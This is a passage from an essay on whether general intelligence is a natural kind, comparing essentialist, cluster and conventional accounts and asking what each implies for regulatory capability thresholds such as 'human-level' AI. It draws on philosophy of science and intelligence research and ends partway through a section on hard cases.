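# Is general intelligence a natural kind? What the answer means for AI capability thresholds

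## What the question asks and why thresholds depend on it

General intelligence is the capacity to cope with many different sorts of problem. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether people have such a capacity. Philosophers of science ask the slightly different question of whether general intelligence is a natural kind, meaning a grouping that researchers discover rather than decide on. The question once concerned humans and, to a lesser extent, other animals. It now also matters in practice because companies and governments write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that take effect when a system becomes capable enough.

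A simple rule of this kind applies stricter safeguards once a system reaches human-level general intelligence. To decide whether a new model has crossed that line, an inspector tests it on mathematics and practical planning, using scales on which an ordinary person scores 60. The model gets 95 for mathematics and 40 for planning. If the two count equally, its average is 67.5 and the safeguards apply. If planning counts double, the average drops to 58.3 and they do not. The wording of the rule gives her no basis for choosing between these weightings, and the problem would be worse with two hundred abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that this situation is normal, because for any formula that turns a set of abilities into one number, someone can produce another that is about as plausible but gives a very different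 result.

The rule picks out one point only if general intelligence exists, if it is a single quantity (or at least the abilities rise and fall together so closely that the weights hardly matter), and if "human-level" marks a definite place on the scale. The last condition is hard to meet because people differ widely and the standard has moved before. Mastery of chess counted as a peak of human intellect until machines achieved it. A drafter can avoid these conditions by writing the tests, the weights and the pass mark into the rule. But the point is then the drafter's choice, and systems just above it may not differ from systems just below it in any way that people care about.

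### Gold, sunflowers and weeds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural when the grouping reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests and actions of human beings. Gold is the usual example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that every sample of gold has the same atomic structure, which accounts for its colour, its malleability and many of its other properties. A chemist who finds that one sample dissolves in mercury at room temperature can therefore expect the same of a nugget that nobody has dug up yet. Philosophers call a category projectible when findings about its observed members extend to unobserved ones.

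Not every category supports projection from observed cases to new ones, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with an invented word. A thing is "grue" if someone first observes it before 2050 and it is green, or first observes it later and it is blue. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first observed in 2051 to be blue. The evidence for the two generalisations is identical, so what makes "green" safe to project must be something about the category, not the number of emeralds observed. Willard Van Orman Quine answered that projectible terms refer to kinds, whose members really are similar, but this leaves the problem of saying which similarities count.

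A biological species supports projection more loosely than gold does. Sunflowers share a large flower head, a tall stem, rough leaves, a need for plenty of sun and an ability to draw arsenic and lead out of the soil. Common ancestry and interbreeding keep these traits together, but an individual plant can lack some of them. The philosopher Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, points out that a tiger with no stripes, no claws and three legs is still a tiger. Despite such exceptions, a grower can use last year's sunflowers to predict how this year's will grow.

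Weeds are different because no biological characteristic sets them apart from other plants. Philosophy Talk's *Is Being Human More Like Being a Weed than Like Being Water?* describes an alien botanist who knows everything about the structure, ecology and evolution of plants on Earth. She still could not pick out the weeds without some lessons from a gardener. Weeds exist, and gardeners are not confused about them, but learning the biology of one weed gives a botanist little reason to expect the next to be similar.

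Natural kinds can include things that people make, despite the word "natural." Rutherfordium, for example, is synthetic but a good candidate for a natural kind. Khalidi's *Cognitive Kinds* lists artificially intelligent systems among the things that people have made and that scientists can still sort into real kinds. So the fact that engineers build AI systems does not settle whether general intelligence is a kind that some of them belong to.

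The inspector needs projectibility most. She can test a model on only a few dozen abilities, and the danger may lie in one she has not tested. If general intelligence is a projectible category, good results on the abilities she tested are evidence about the rest, but otherwise they are evidence only about the abilities she tested. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that a high IQ test score does not warrant assuming that an AI system has broad abilities, whatever such a score goes along with in people. Some philosophers think projectibility is all that makes a kind natural. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, equates a kind's naturalness with its degree of projectibility, so a grouping can be more or less natural.

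### Three accounts

The essentialist account treats general intelligence as a natural kind like gold. On this account, all generally intelligent systems share one underlying property, which explains their abilities. A researcher who identified that property would know what to look for in a person, a crow or a machine.

The cluster-kind account models general intelligence on biological species. It defines general intelligence as a set of abilities that tend to occur together because some mechanism links them, with no single ability required. Whether a machine has general intelligence then depends largely on whether a similar mechanism links its abilities.

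On the conventional account, general intelligence is more like the category "weed". The separate abilities are real, but people decide which ones to include and how much each one counts, depending on their purposes. People with different purposes could draw the boundary differently without being mistaken.

The conventional account is narrower than the philosophical doctrine called conventionalism, whose strongest form treats even the chemical elements as human constructions. A person can accept that gold is a natural kind and deny that general intelligence is one. A conventional category can also be useful. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, points out that "married person" depends entirely on social convention, yet in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. *From naturalness to materiality* takes a mixed position, placing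 intelligence, along with poverty and disability, among categories that reflect structures open to empirical study but have boundaries that respond to human interests.

### Existence, unity and boundary

People who argue about general intelligence often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether it exists, whether it is one thing or many, and whether it has a boundary.

Sometimes a category turns out to be empty, as when chemists stopped recognising "phlogisticated air" as a substance after Lavoisier. Doubts that general intelligence exists usually begin with humans. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, ask whether humans are truly general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people cannot detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that almost any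 human plan fails on the sea floor. These examples count against unlimited generality, which hardly anyone needs to defend, but not against the modest claim that some systems can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments than others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that claim but doubt that anything unified underlies it.

That doubt concerns unity, which is a separate question from existence. Jade exists, but the name covers two distinct minerals, so jade is not one natural kind. Memory may be a similar case. Khalidi reports an argument that memory as a whole is not a natural kind, although memory for events and memory for facts may each be one. General intelligence could likewise divide into parts that are each real. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses "realism" for the view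 that intelligence is both real and a single universal capacity. A footnote acknowledges that the two claims are separable and says that AI researchers tend to hold them together. Combining them makes it easy to mistake evidence that one ability can exist without another, which counts against unity, for evidence that intelligence does not exist.

Whether a category has a sharp boundary is a separate question. Chlorine atoms have seventeen protons and argon atoms have eighteen. No atom can have a number in between, so nobody has to decide where to draw the line between them. Some philosophers think a natural kind must be separated from other kinds by this sort of gap. Others, such as John Dupré, reject this requirement.

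### Kinds and dimensions

A capacity can be real and unified without having a natural threshold. Height, for example, has causes in genes and nutrition, can be measured accurately, and predicts which doorways will be too low for a person, but there is no natural point at which "tall" begins. A tailor and a basketball coach will put that point in different places, and measuring height more accurately will not make them agree.

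*Is metaphor a natural kind?* uses weight to make a similar point. Things heavier than 50 kilograms form an exact class that is easy to check, but the class supports few or no generalisations because its members have nothing else in common. Finding a cut-off at which something else also changes is much harder than setting a precise one.

According to Serpico, the psychologist Nick Haslam holds that natural kinds involve categories rather than dimensions, so traits that vary along a dimension are not kinds in the narrow sense. Serpico finds this convincing and applies it to intelligence as behavioural geneticists describe it, a trait that everyone has to some degree, much like height. He adds that such a trait is a single property, whereas a question about kinds normally concerns a collection of properties. For instance, it makes sense to ask whether depression is a natural kind, but much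 less sense to ask this of low mood, a symptom of depression that comes in degrees.

Serpico's comparison of two sorts of intellectual disability shows why the question matters. Phenylketonuria is a metabolic disorder in which the body cannot process phenylalanine, a substance in many foods. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and brain and disturbs neural development. Everyone with the condition shares that cause, so there is a fact about who has it. Most intellectual disability is instead the low end of a scale, which people can reach through birth complications, poor nutrition, head injuries, lack of schooling or some mixture of these, none of them necessary. Clinicians drew the line at an IQ of 70 and marked off grades below it at 50, 35 and 20. The American diagnostic manual later changed its criteria for severity from IQ to how well a person copes with daily life.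 It did so because the profession had changed its mind about what the grades were for, not because anyone had found an error in the old numbers, as a chemist might find one in an atomic number.

Haslam's point applies only to kinds "in the narrow sense". The cluster-kind account allows a kind to have blurred edges, and Serpico explores whether intelligence could be a kind of that sort before concluding that there is no need to treat it as a kind at all. Haslam's point also doesn't rule out a break within a dimension, such as the point on the temperature scale where water freezes.

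### AGI and capability thresholds

The level that the inspector's rule refers to is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical AI system that matches or outperforms people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also quotes a 1997 definition that required a system to rival the human brain in complexity and speed and to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. A machine could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other.

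A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a safety policy or a law requires new measures. Several AI companies have adopted such thresholds, mostly for particular dangerous abilities. The threshold in the imagined rule, "human-level general intelligence", is very broad. A drafter can set a threshold in two ways.

A drafter can set a capability threshold in two ways. One is to put it at a natural break, like the freezing point of water, where many properties change together. The drafter is then claiming that systems above the threshold differ from those below it in much more than their test scores, and evidence could show that claim to be false. The other is to choose a point on a scale, as a town does when it sets a speed limit. Nothing changes abruptly at 50 kilometres an hour, but the limit can still be a good one, because danger rises with speed and drivers need a number.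 The town has to defend its choice by weighing accidents against delay, and should expect to revise it when cars or roads change. Problems arise when a drafter chooses a point on a scale and then defends it as though it were a natural break.

Whether AGI marks a break is in dispute. *AGI is not a milestone*, a newsletter essay from AI as Normal Technology, denies that AGI is a discontinuity in either the properties or the effects of AI systems, and concludes that a company's announcement of AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on. The essay also asks why AGI's arrival would not be obvious if the milestone is so momentous. It plainly is not obvious, since a commentary in *Nature* declared that large language models already qualify as AGI, and Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, rejected the claim. But this disagreement is weaker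 evidence against a break than it looks, because people who use "AGI" in different senses will disagree about whether it applies even if there is a sharp break under one of them.

Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, observes that many people use "AGI" to predict a phase change, after which things will be quite different. She advises naming the milestone expected to cause the change and explaining why it would. One of her examples is the full automation of AI research, which could lead to rapid, self-reinforcing growth in capability. A threshold there might sit at a natural break even if general intelligence is not a natural kind, because the case for it would rest on how AI research feeds back into itself.

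## The essentialist account: one underlying property

If general intelligence were like gold, the inspector would look for the one property that makes a system generally intelligent and treat the test scores as signs of it. She would not have to decide how to weigh planning against mathematics. This view of kinds owes much to the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam.

In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, Kripke imagines that the air around the world's gold mines creates an optical illusion that makes a blue metal look yellow. If people discovered the illusion, newspapers would announce that gold is blue, not that gold does not exist. Conversely, iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks like gold to an untrained eye but is a different substance. Having atomic number 79 is what makes something gold. People had used the word "gold" for thousands of years before anyone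 knew about protons, so they were talking about a kind whose nature they had yet to discover.

Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, makes a similar point about lemons. Calling a fruit a lemon suggests that an "essential nature" it shares with other lemons probably accounts for its peel and taste. We discover that nature through science, not by consulting a dictionary. Putnam's examples of such natures are a lemon's chromosome structure and an acid's ability to donate protons.

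Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names*, denies that Putnam was an essentialist, although philosophers often speak of a single Kripke–Putnam theory. For Putnam, two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and what is important depends on people's interests. The essentialist account of intelligence needs Kripke's stricter view, on which membership in a kind does not depend on those interests.

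### What the property would have to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an essence as a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for a thing to belong to a kind. For general intelligence, the essence must also be a single property that explains a system's breadth of ability.

If general intelligence is a single underlying property, test scores are less decisive than they seem. A machine that had stored the answers to every exam could pass them all without having the property, just as fool's gold looks like gold but is a different substance. A brilliant person with a high fever might fail every exam and still have it.

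It also means that a cause of differences between people may not be the property the essentialist is looking for. Tyre pressure may explain why one car outruns another of the same model, but it doesn't make either of them a car. Psychologists have mostly tried to explain why some people score higher than others, so their theories have to be extended somewhat before they can serve as theories of what general intelligence is.

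### Mental energy

The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the oldest candidate. He found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he summarised the pattern with a single quantity, g. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) suggested that g is the amount of general mental energy driving separate "engines" for different tasks. A person with plenty of energy does fairly well at everything, whereas a good engine for arithmetic helps only with arithmetic.

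Spearman's evidence included an experiment by Lehmann, who measured how hard a person could pull while doing mental arithmetic. The pull was about 20 per cent weaker than expected in one trial and 22 per cent weaker in another. Lehmann found that water flowing through different pipes from one reservoir obeyed the same law. His result suggests that mental arithmetic and muscular effort compete for a limited resource. But that resource could be attention rather than energy, and the experiment is no evidence that cleverer people have more of it.

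Other psychologists objected that nobody could define a unit of mental energy. Spearman answered that Auguste Comte had declared that nobody could know what stars are made of, shortly before astronomers worked it out. As a compromise, he suggested that doubters say only that the mind behaves "as if" such an energy existed. An essentialist can't accept that compromise, because a convenient fiction doesn't explain anyone's abilities.

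*Mitochondria as the Linchpin of General Intelligence* (Geary, 2019) proposes a physical basis for the energy. In this account, the most fundamental biological cause of differences in g is the efficiency of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. This would also explain why people with higher g tend to be healthier and age better.

Matzel, Crawford and Sauce (2020), in *Déjà vu All Over Again*, ask why smarter people do not run faster if the same energy supply limits both thought and muscle. They also cite a small study in which children with mitochondrial disease who had never had a seizure had an average IQ of 100, although another study found lower scores among patients in general. Matzel had once made a similar proposal about a protein that helps nerve cells release chemical signals, but he gave it up when experiments on animals found no differences in the protein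 that could account for differences in general performance. Ujma and Kovacs (2020), in *The Mitochondrial Theory of g Is Incompatible with Genetic Evidence*, add that the theory requires genes affecting g to work through the mitochondria, which does not fit what geneticists have found.

Geary's reply to critics, *Mitochondrial Functions, Cognition, and the Evolution of Intelligence* (2020), describes g as the product of brain networks that efficient mitochondria support. On this account, the networks explain the breadth of human ability, while the mitochondria keep the networks running. Even if Geary is right about why people differ, mitochondria could not be the essence of general intelligence, because yeast has them and computers do not.

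### Processing speed

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed mental speed instead. A faster mind can complete more steps before the information it is holding fades, which should help with almost any hard problem. Jensen measured how quickly people lifted a finger from a button when a light came on, and how long they then took to reach a target.

According to Matzel and colleagues, the time people take to move has almost no relationship with IQ, and the time they take to decide has a correlation of only about 0.20, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in scores. Even this small link may not be due to speed. People with low scores can often decide as fast as anyone else, but they have more very slow responses, which raise their averages. Matzel and colleagues attribute these slow responses to lapses of attention.

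Speed is no better a candidate for the essence of general intelligence. A chess program on a faster computer plays better chess, but it still cannot plan a shopping trip.

### A common core of problem-solving

Energy and speed are features of the machinery. A more ambitious proposal is that the problems themselves have something in common, so that one way of thinking works on nearly all of them. A version of the argument appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website that accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. With the steps that an essentialist has to add at the end, it runs as follows:

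1. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but humans in machines have flown faster and dived deeper.
2. Human ancestors lived neither in the sky nor in the deep ocean, so natural selection cannot have given people special instincts for either.
3. People must therefore owe these feats to a capacity to learn about unfamiliar domains and solve problems in them.
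4. Natural selection produced that capacity by rewarding success at much simpler problems, few of them harder than building a spear.
5. So spears, aircraft and submarines must have something in common as problems, which a single capacity exploits.
6. Evolution found that capacity without looking for it, so engineers who train machines on varied problems can find it too.

If Anyone Builds It offers some evidence from machines. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not even play checkers. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. The site concludes that some methods are much more general than others, but acknowledges that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality or an agreed way to measure the range of problems a system can handle.

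It does suggest what the core might be. Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited and could even help to design the streets of another town. On this suggestion, general intelligence has less to do with how much a system knows than with whether it learns the way Beth does.

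The argument is strong against the idea that human abilities are a bundle of instincts, one for each task, but it gives much weaker support to the idea of a single capacity. Learning about unfamiliar domains might depend on language, imitation, memory and planning, each with its own history. The site itself describes reusable "mental gears", in the plural.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky had argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. They mainly debated whether an AI system could improve itself so fast that one project would overtake the rest of the world. The answer depended partly on whether intelligence is one thing that a system can improve or a collection of many tools.

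Yudkowsky pointed out that only a few million years separate humans from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees. That left natural selection little time to build many new mental tools, so he inferred that it had improved something general. An AI system that improved the same thing in itself would get better at everything, including self-improvement.

Hanson saw intelligence as an average of abilities at many mental tasks. He thought that minds and programs are powerful because they contain many useful tools and much knowledge, most of it from small innovations by different people. In his view, humans pulled ahead of other apes largely because culture let them keep and copy one another's discoveries.

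Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero, without studying human games, learned to play Go better than any human. Yudkowsky took this as support for his side, since a fairly simple system had overtaken centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that success at one narrow game gives little idea of how many tools a broad range of jobs would need.

Large language models have not settled this disagreement. One training method gives a model the ability to write poems, programs and proofs, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But the models learn from an enormous written record of human culture, where Hanson thought most of the useful content was. One can also accept Yudkowsky's view of intelligence and reject his forecast, because intelligence could be a single property and still be hard to improve.

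### Many parts, or one part and a culture

Serpico makes a comparison that supports Hanson's view. Some animals escape from predators faster than others, and a biologist can measure the difference. But it would be odd to look for genes for "escape velocity", because an animal's speed depends on several traits, such as its muscles and lungs, and it makes more sense to study those. Breadth of ability could likewise be real and measurable without having a single source.

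Culture raises a different difficulty. No one has ever built a submarine alone from raw materials, so the comparison with the whale is between one animal and thousands of engineers drawing on several centuries of metallurgy. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, including other people, language and tools. They compare it to a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb even though none of its parts can do so alone.

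An essentialist can reply that culture does not have the same effect on every individual. Chimpanzees raised in human homes were surrounded by human language and tools, but they did not develop human-level abilities. Something in the individual must therefore matter too. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether that something is one property or several.

Barack and Jaegle also deny that intelligence is a mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce it. Human brains differ from one another and from artificial neural networks. The shared property could be more abstract than any piece of machinery, since a brain and a computer can both build maps, but Barack and Jaegle warn that a description abstract enough to cover every intelligent system may no longer identify a mechanism, and may mean only that the system tends to succeed.

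### Naming and explaining

At that point the account risks explaining an ability by giving it a name. In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to put people to sleep. Saying that humans can solve many sorts of problem because they have general problem-solving ability has the same flaw. Putnam notes that anyone can find a single property common to all lemons by inventing "the property of being a lemon".

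The best defence of the essentialist account is that people can name a kind before they can explain it, as they named gold before they knew about atomic number. But Kripke cautions that people could have been wrong when they supposed that tigers formed one kind before they knew anything about a tiger's insides. They had good reason to suppose it, because animals that look alike, live together and mate usually do turn out to be one kind. We have no similar record of success for general intelligence. Humans are the only undisputed example, and they are all related, so whatever they share may come from common descent rather than from the nature of intelligence.

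Learning in Beth's way is the most promising candidate because, unlike "general problem-solving ability", it predicts where a learner may do worse as well as where it should do better. A map-builder should do much better than a memoriser on new routes but may do worse on familiar ones. If researchers looked for that pattern and didn't find it, that would count against the explanation.

### Heritability and folk essentialism

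Some people have thought genetics already shows that intelligence is a fixed inner property. Jensen wrote in 1969 that IQ tests reflect "innate, genetically determined aspects of intellectual ability". Serpico sees such claims as examples of what the philosopher Paul Griffiths calls folk essentialism, the habit of thinking that living things have inner natures that determine before birth how they will turn out.

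Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and one set of environments, that goes along with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Estimates of the heritability of IQ usually fall between 0.5 and 0.8. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences, so a figure of 0.8 does not mean that genes make up 80 per cent of anyone's intelligence. Genes are responsible for people having two arms, but in a population where the only people with fewer lost one in a war, the heritability of having two arms is zero. Outcomes with a genetic cause can also be changed. Phenylketonuria is a genetic disorder, for example, but a controlled diet can prevent much of the harm it causes.

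The genetic evidence is also less clear than the heritability figures suggest. In 2020 Matzel and colleagues reported that twin and family studies attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the variation in intelligence to genes, while known gene variants explained only 5 to 10 per cent. One explanation they favour is that the effects of small genetic differences grow as people choose their own surroundings. A child who finds reading slightly easier may read more, and so become much better at it. The resulting difference in ability would count as heritable even though much of it came from reading more.

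Defenders of heritability research can fairly reply that it is about differences within a population, and that the figures can be sound even if some readers misuse them. An essentialist can also give up the claim about fixity, since people could acquire or improve an underlying property. Serpico's charge therefore removes one argument for a single inner property but does not rule one out. A higher heritability figure would not help the essentialist much either, because height is also highly heritable and many genes contribute to it.

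### What the account predicts

If one property underlies general intelligence, then improving it should raise all of a system's abilities together, including those that nobody trained. Chess lessons that improve only chess have not improved that property. A good night's sleep also raises most of a person's test scores, however, so broad improvement doesn't prove that general intelligence has increased. The property might also improve without raising every ability. In Spearman's analogy, general intelligence is energy that powers a separate engine for each ability, and extra energy would do little for an ability whose engine was broken. In AI, scores on different tests can rise together because of a shared property or because developers work on many skills at once. A better experiment would be to change only the proposed property and see whether untrained abilities improved.

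The account also predicts that the same property will turn up in intelligent systems with separate origins, just as gold on a distant planet would have atomic number 79. Finding it in both humans and chimpanzees would prove little, because they could have inherited it from a common ancestor. Octopuses would be a harder test, because the octopus and human lineages split long before either had a complex brain. Machines share no ancestors with humans, but a language model that learns from human writing may pick up human ways of thinking from it. Researchers would also have to specify the property before looking for it, because any two systems that solve many sorts of problem have at least that ability in common.

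## The cluster account: abilities held together by causes

The cluster-kind account appeals to causes that keep abilities together, rather than to a single shared property. Most versions are based on the homeostatic property cluster theory, which the philosopher Richard Boyd developed around 1990. Boyd borrowed "homeostasis" from biology, where it means the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady, and used it for whatever keeps a group of properties together.

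In *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, Onishi and Serpico (2021) trace the theory to a worry that Boyd found in Ian Hacking's work. A category with blurred edges and no defining property seems to be a human grouping rather than a natural one. Boyd replied that a category can be natural without a definition, so long as some mechanism makes its properties occur together.

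### Boyd's theory

In 2013 the biologists Malcolm Burrows and Gregory Sutton found tiny gears on the hind legs of a young planthopper, a small insect. The gears keep the two legs in step when it jumps. Young planthoppers of that species also share a body shape, a diet of plant sap and many other properties, and all of these form a cluster. None of these properties is necessary for belonging to the species. A planthopper that hatched with a deformed leg and no gears would still belong, and every adult has lost its gears by the end of moulting.

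These traits form a cluster and not just a list because a mechanism helps keep them together. As with sunflowers, it includes ancestry, interbreeding, a shared pattern of growth and the same pressures from natural selection. These causes explain why a biologist who has seen gears on one planthopper can expect them on the next. Such an intricate structure is unlikely to be an accident, and whatever produced it in one insect is probably at work in the others.

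In Boyd's theory, a correlation between properties is not enough to make a kind; something must cause them to tend to occur together. Nothing does this for being red, being ten years old and belonging to a dentist, so an object's having two of these properties is no evidence that it has the third. If general intelligence is a cluster kind, something must make planning, arithmetic, language and the other abilities tend to occur in the same individuals.

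### Serpico's model of IQ

Serpico worked out what such a theory of human intelligence would look like. He starts with two people who have the same low IQ. One may do badly on the verbal parts of the test and the other on the mathematical parts. Two people with the same high IQ can differ just as much, so there seems to be no single process that everyone with a given score must share.

In Serpico's model, IQ represents the cluster. It measures how people behave in a test room and is not a process in the mind. The cluster includes performance on the subtests and, at a deeper level, the cognitive processes people use to solve the problems. Some genes or brain features may belong to it too, although nobody yet knows which ones matter. The mechanism is g, which here means a real cause inside people and not only Spearman's statistical summary. Intelligence is the kind, and every human being belongs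 to it.

The model keeps g but does not require intelligence to have an essence. People can combine their cognitive processes in different ways, so no single process is necessary for a given score. A person with an intellectual disability, a person of average ability and a genius all have the same mechanism, but it works differently in each of them. The model also offers a way to answer Haslam's objection that dimensions are not kinds. IQ varies along a scale, but on this model intelligence is the connected set of properties that underlies IQ.

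Serpico built the model but argues against it. It works only if g is a mechanism, and test scores alone cannot establish that, since they may correlate merely because the tests make overlapping demands. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, point out that "g" refers to both a statistic that describes a population's scores and a general ability in each person's brain. Few psychologists doubt the statistic, but many neuroscientists doubt the general ability.

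Serpico concludes that if there is no such ability, IQ is just a set of properties, like those of the dentist's red object. Intelligence would then be like "escape velocity", with no single source, although particular processes such as working memory may turn out to be kinds themselves. Serpico sees no need to treat intelligence as a kind in any sense.

His argument doesn't establish that conclusion, because even if g is not the mechanism, something else might be. Boyd allowed a mechanism to consist of several causes, and abilities that strengthen one another as a child grows up (psychologists call this mutualism) could stay together without any g. Serpico and Frixione discuss mutualism and still conclude that "intelligence" is an everyday word that lumps together distinct processes. But a planthopper's legs and mouthparts are also distinct, and they still occur together. On Boyd's account,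 whether intelligence is a natural kind depends on whether something makes the processes occur together, and Serpico's argument leaves that open.

### Counting mechanisms

Boyd allowed a mechanism to be one cause or several, and to lie inside or outside the things it explains. The drawback is that somebody then has to decide which causes make up the mechanism that defines a kind.

On Boyd's theory, a scientist should split a category that has two mechanisms and merge categories that share one. If schizophrenia arises from two mechanisms, it is two disorders, and if major and minor depression arise from the same mechanism, they are one. Following this advice requires counting mechanisms. The philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2009 that the count depends on what the scientist wants to know, not on nature alone. Onishi and Serpico set out three reasons why he thought so.

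It is often unclear where a mechanism ends. A child's abilities depend on her brain, but also on food, parents and teachers. A neuroscientist will probably leave teachers out of the mechanism, but an education minister has good reason to include them.

The count also depends on how much detail goes into the description. No two brains are alike cell by cell, so at that level each person would be the only member of a kind. If a brain and a language model are both described loosely, as things that learn by correcting their errors, they have the same mechanism. Craver argues that any detectable difference has some effect, so even if we count only the differences that affect behaviour, a person must still judge which effects are too small to matter.

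Finally, mechanisms and clusters do not always match one to one. People catch HIV in several ways and develop the same illness, while late-stage syphilis can differ greatly between patients. Doctors may classify HIV cases by how people caught the virus if they want to prevent it, but will look at what it is doing in the body if they want to treat it. Similarly, phenylketonuria and a head injury can both lead to an IQ score of 60.

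Onishi and Serpico accept that human interests will always play some part in sorting things into kinds. They deny that this makes the kinds unreal, because the world determines which categories serve a given purpose. *Cognitive Kinds* argues similarly that our interests determine which causes we attend to but do not usually change those causes.

Some categories still serve many more purposes than others. Onishi and Serpico's example is two Japanese crabs, the Echizen and the Matsuba, which differ greatly in taste and price but belong to the same species. The names are brands that show where the crabs were brought ashore. People who call the difference "not real" mean that it exists but matters only to cooks and sellers, whereas a species matters for many other purposes.

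The inspector wants to predict abilities she has not tested, so she needs to describe mechanisms at a level of detail where systems that share a mechanism also share those abilities. "Learns by correcting its errors" is probably too broad, since it covers spam filters as well as people. Craver's problem is therefore less serious for her than for someone who wants a single classification for every purpose. But a regulator worried about unemployment might need a different level of detail, and so a different boundary.

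Diseases illustrate what a successful cluster account would look like. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson defends Boyd's appeal to mechanisms in the case of diseases. A disease's symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to go together because of its pathophysiology, the disturbed process in the body, which doctors can often find and interfere with. Nobody has yet identified a comparable mechanism for general intelligence.

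### Weaker versions

The philosopher Matthew Slater avoids counting mechanisms by leaving them out of the definition. He requires only that a cluster be stable, meaning that having some of its properties reliably indicates having the rest. He compares it to a clique of friends in which, if three are at the mall, the others probably are too. General intelligence would meet this weak requirement if some abilities reliably indicated the others in the circumstances that interest psychologists, whatever the reason.

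Onishi and Serpico object that Slater cannot explain why we should expect a newly discovered property to belong to the cluster. If we find gears on one planthopper, we need some idea of why planthoppers resemble one another before we can expect gears on another. A list of the traits they are known to share isn't enough. The inspector faces the same problem with an untested ability. If every new test so far had fitted the old pattern, that would be some evidence that the next one would too, but largely because it would suggest that the pattern has a cause.

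Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, explains natural kinds by the causal relations among their properties but does not require homeostasis. He pictures properties as points in a network, with arrows running from causes to effects. A natural kind is usually a point, or a small group of points, with many arrows leading out of it. The core properties of gold are its atomic number and one of the few mass numbers that make its nucleus stable. Under the right conditions, these produce derivative properties such as its colour, density and melting point, and nothing has to keep the properties in balance.

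On this view, how natural a kind is depends on how varied its derivative properties are and how strictly its properties are connected. Gold has a great variety of derivative properties. Electrons have few, but their properties are very strictly connected. The properties of tigers are more loosely connected than those of gold or electrons, since many changes in their surroundings can stop tigers from hunting. Kinds can also have blurred boundaries. Khalidi borrows an image from the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who observed that we can still speak of separate forests on two hills when a few trees are scattered across the plain between them.

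For general intelligence to be a kind of this sort, a few core capacities would have to cause many others. Working memory and the ability to learn from a handful of examples are plausible candidates. Because causation would run from the core capacities to the other abilities, damage to a core capacity should weaken many of them, but forgetting how to play chess should not make someone worse at learning.

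Onishi and Serpico reply that people can draw the same network in different ways. Suppose a person can solve a class of problems by combining good reasoning with either language or visual imagery. One researcher may see a single kind with two varieties, and another may see two kinds that share a part. They could agree about every cause and still disagree about the number of kinds.

In *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, Serpico and Guala (2025) propose distinguishing kinds by how their members develop over time as well as by the properties they share. A child and a machine with equal scores might then belong to different kinds if the child keeps learning from her mistakes and the machine stays the same until its developer retrains it.

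### Four hard cases

Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, could form almost no lasting memories of new events afterwards, yet his IQ remained above average. On the cluster-kind account, he still had general intelligence because he kept most of the abilities in the cluster, and no single one is necessary. An injury to the mechanism that holds the cluster together would be more serious, because a child who could not learn from experience at all would never acquire most of the other abilities.

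Some savants can name the day of the week for any date in the past century but cannot shop or travel without help. The calendar skill alone would not make anyone generally intelligent. But many savants can also follow a conversation, recognise their relatives and make a sandwich. IQ tests leave out these abilities because nearly everyone has them. A savant who has them belongs to the human cluster, with an unusual profile. We cannot infer a savant's other skills from the calendar skill, so an inspector who tested only that skill would be badly misled.

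Suppose octopuses had much the same cluster of abilities as people, produced by a very different nervous system, with most of its neurons in the arms. Slater could put octopuses and people in one kind, because he does not ask what produces the cluster. Boyd's theory, read strictly, would separate them. Khalidi's answer would depend on whether the same core capacities produced the cluster in both. How different the two mechanisms are would again depend on how much detail we used to describe them.

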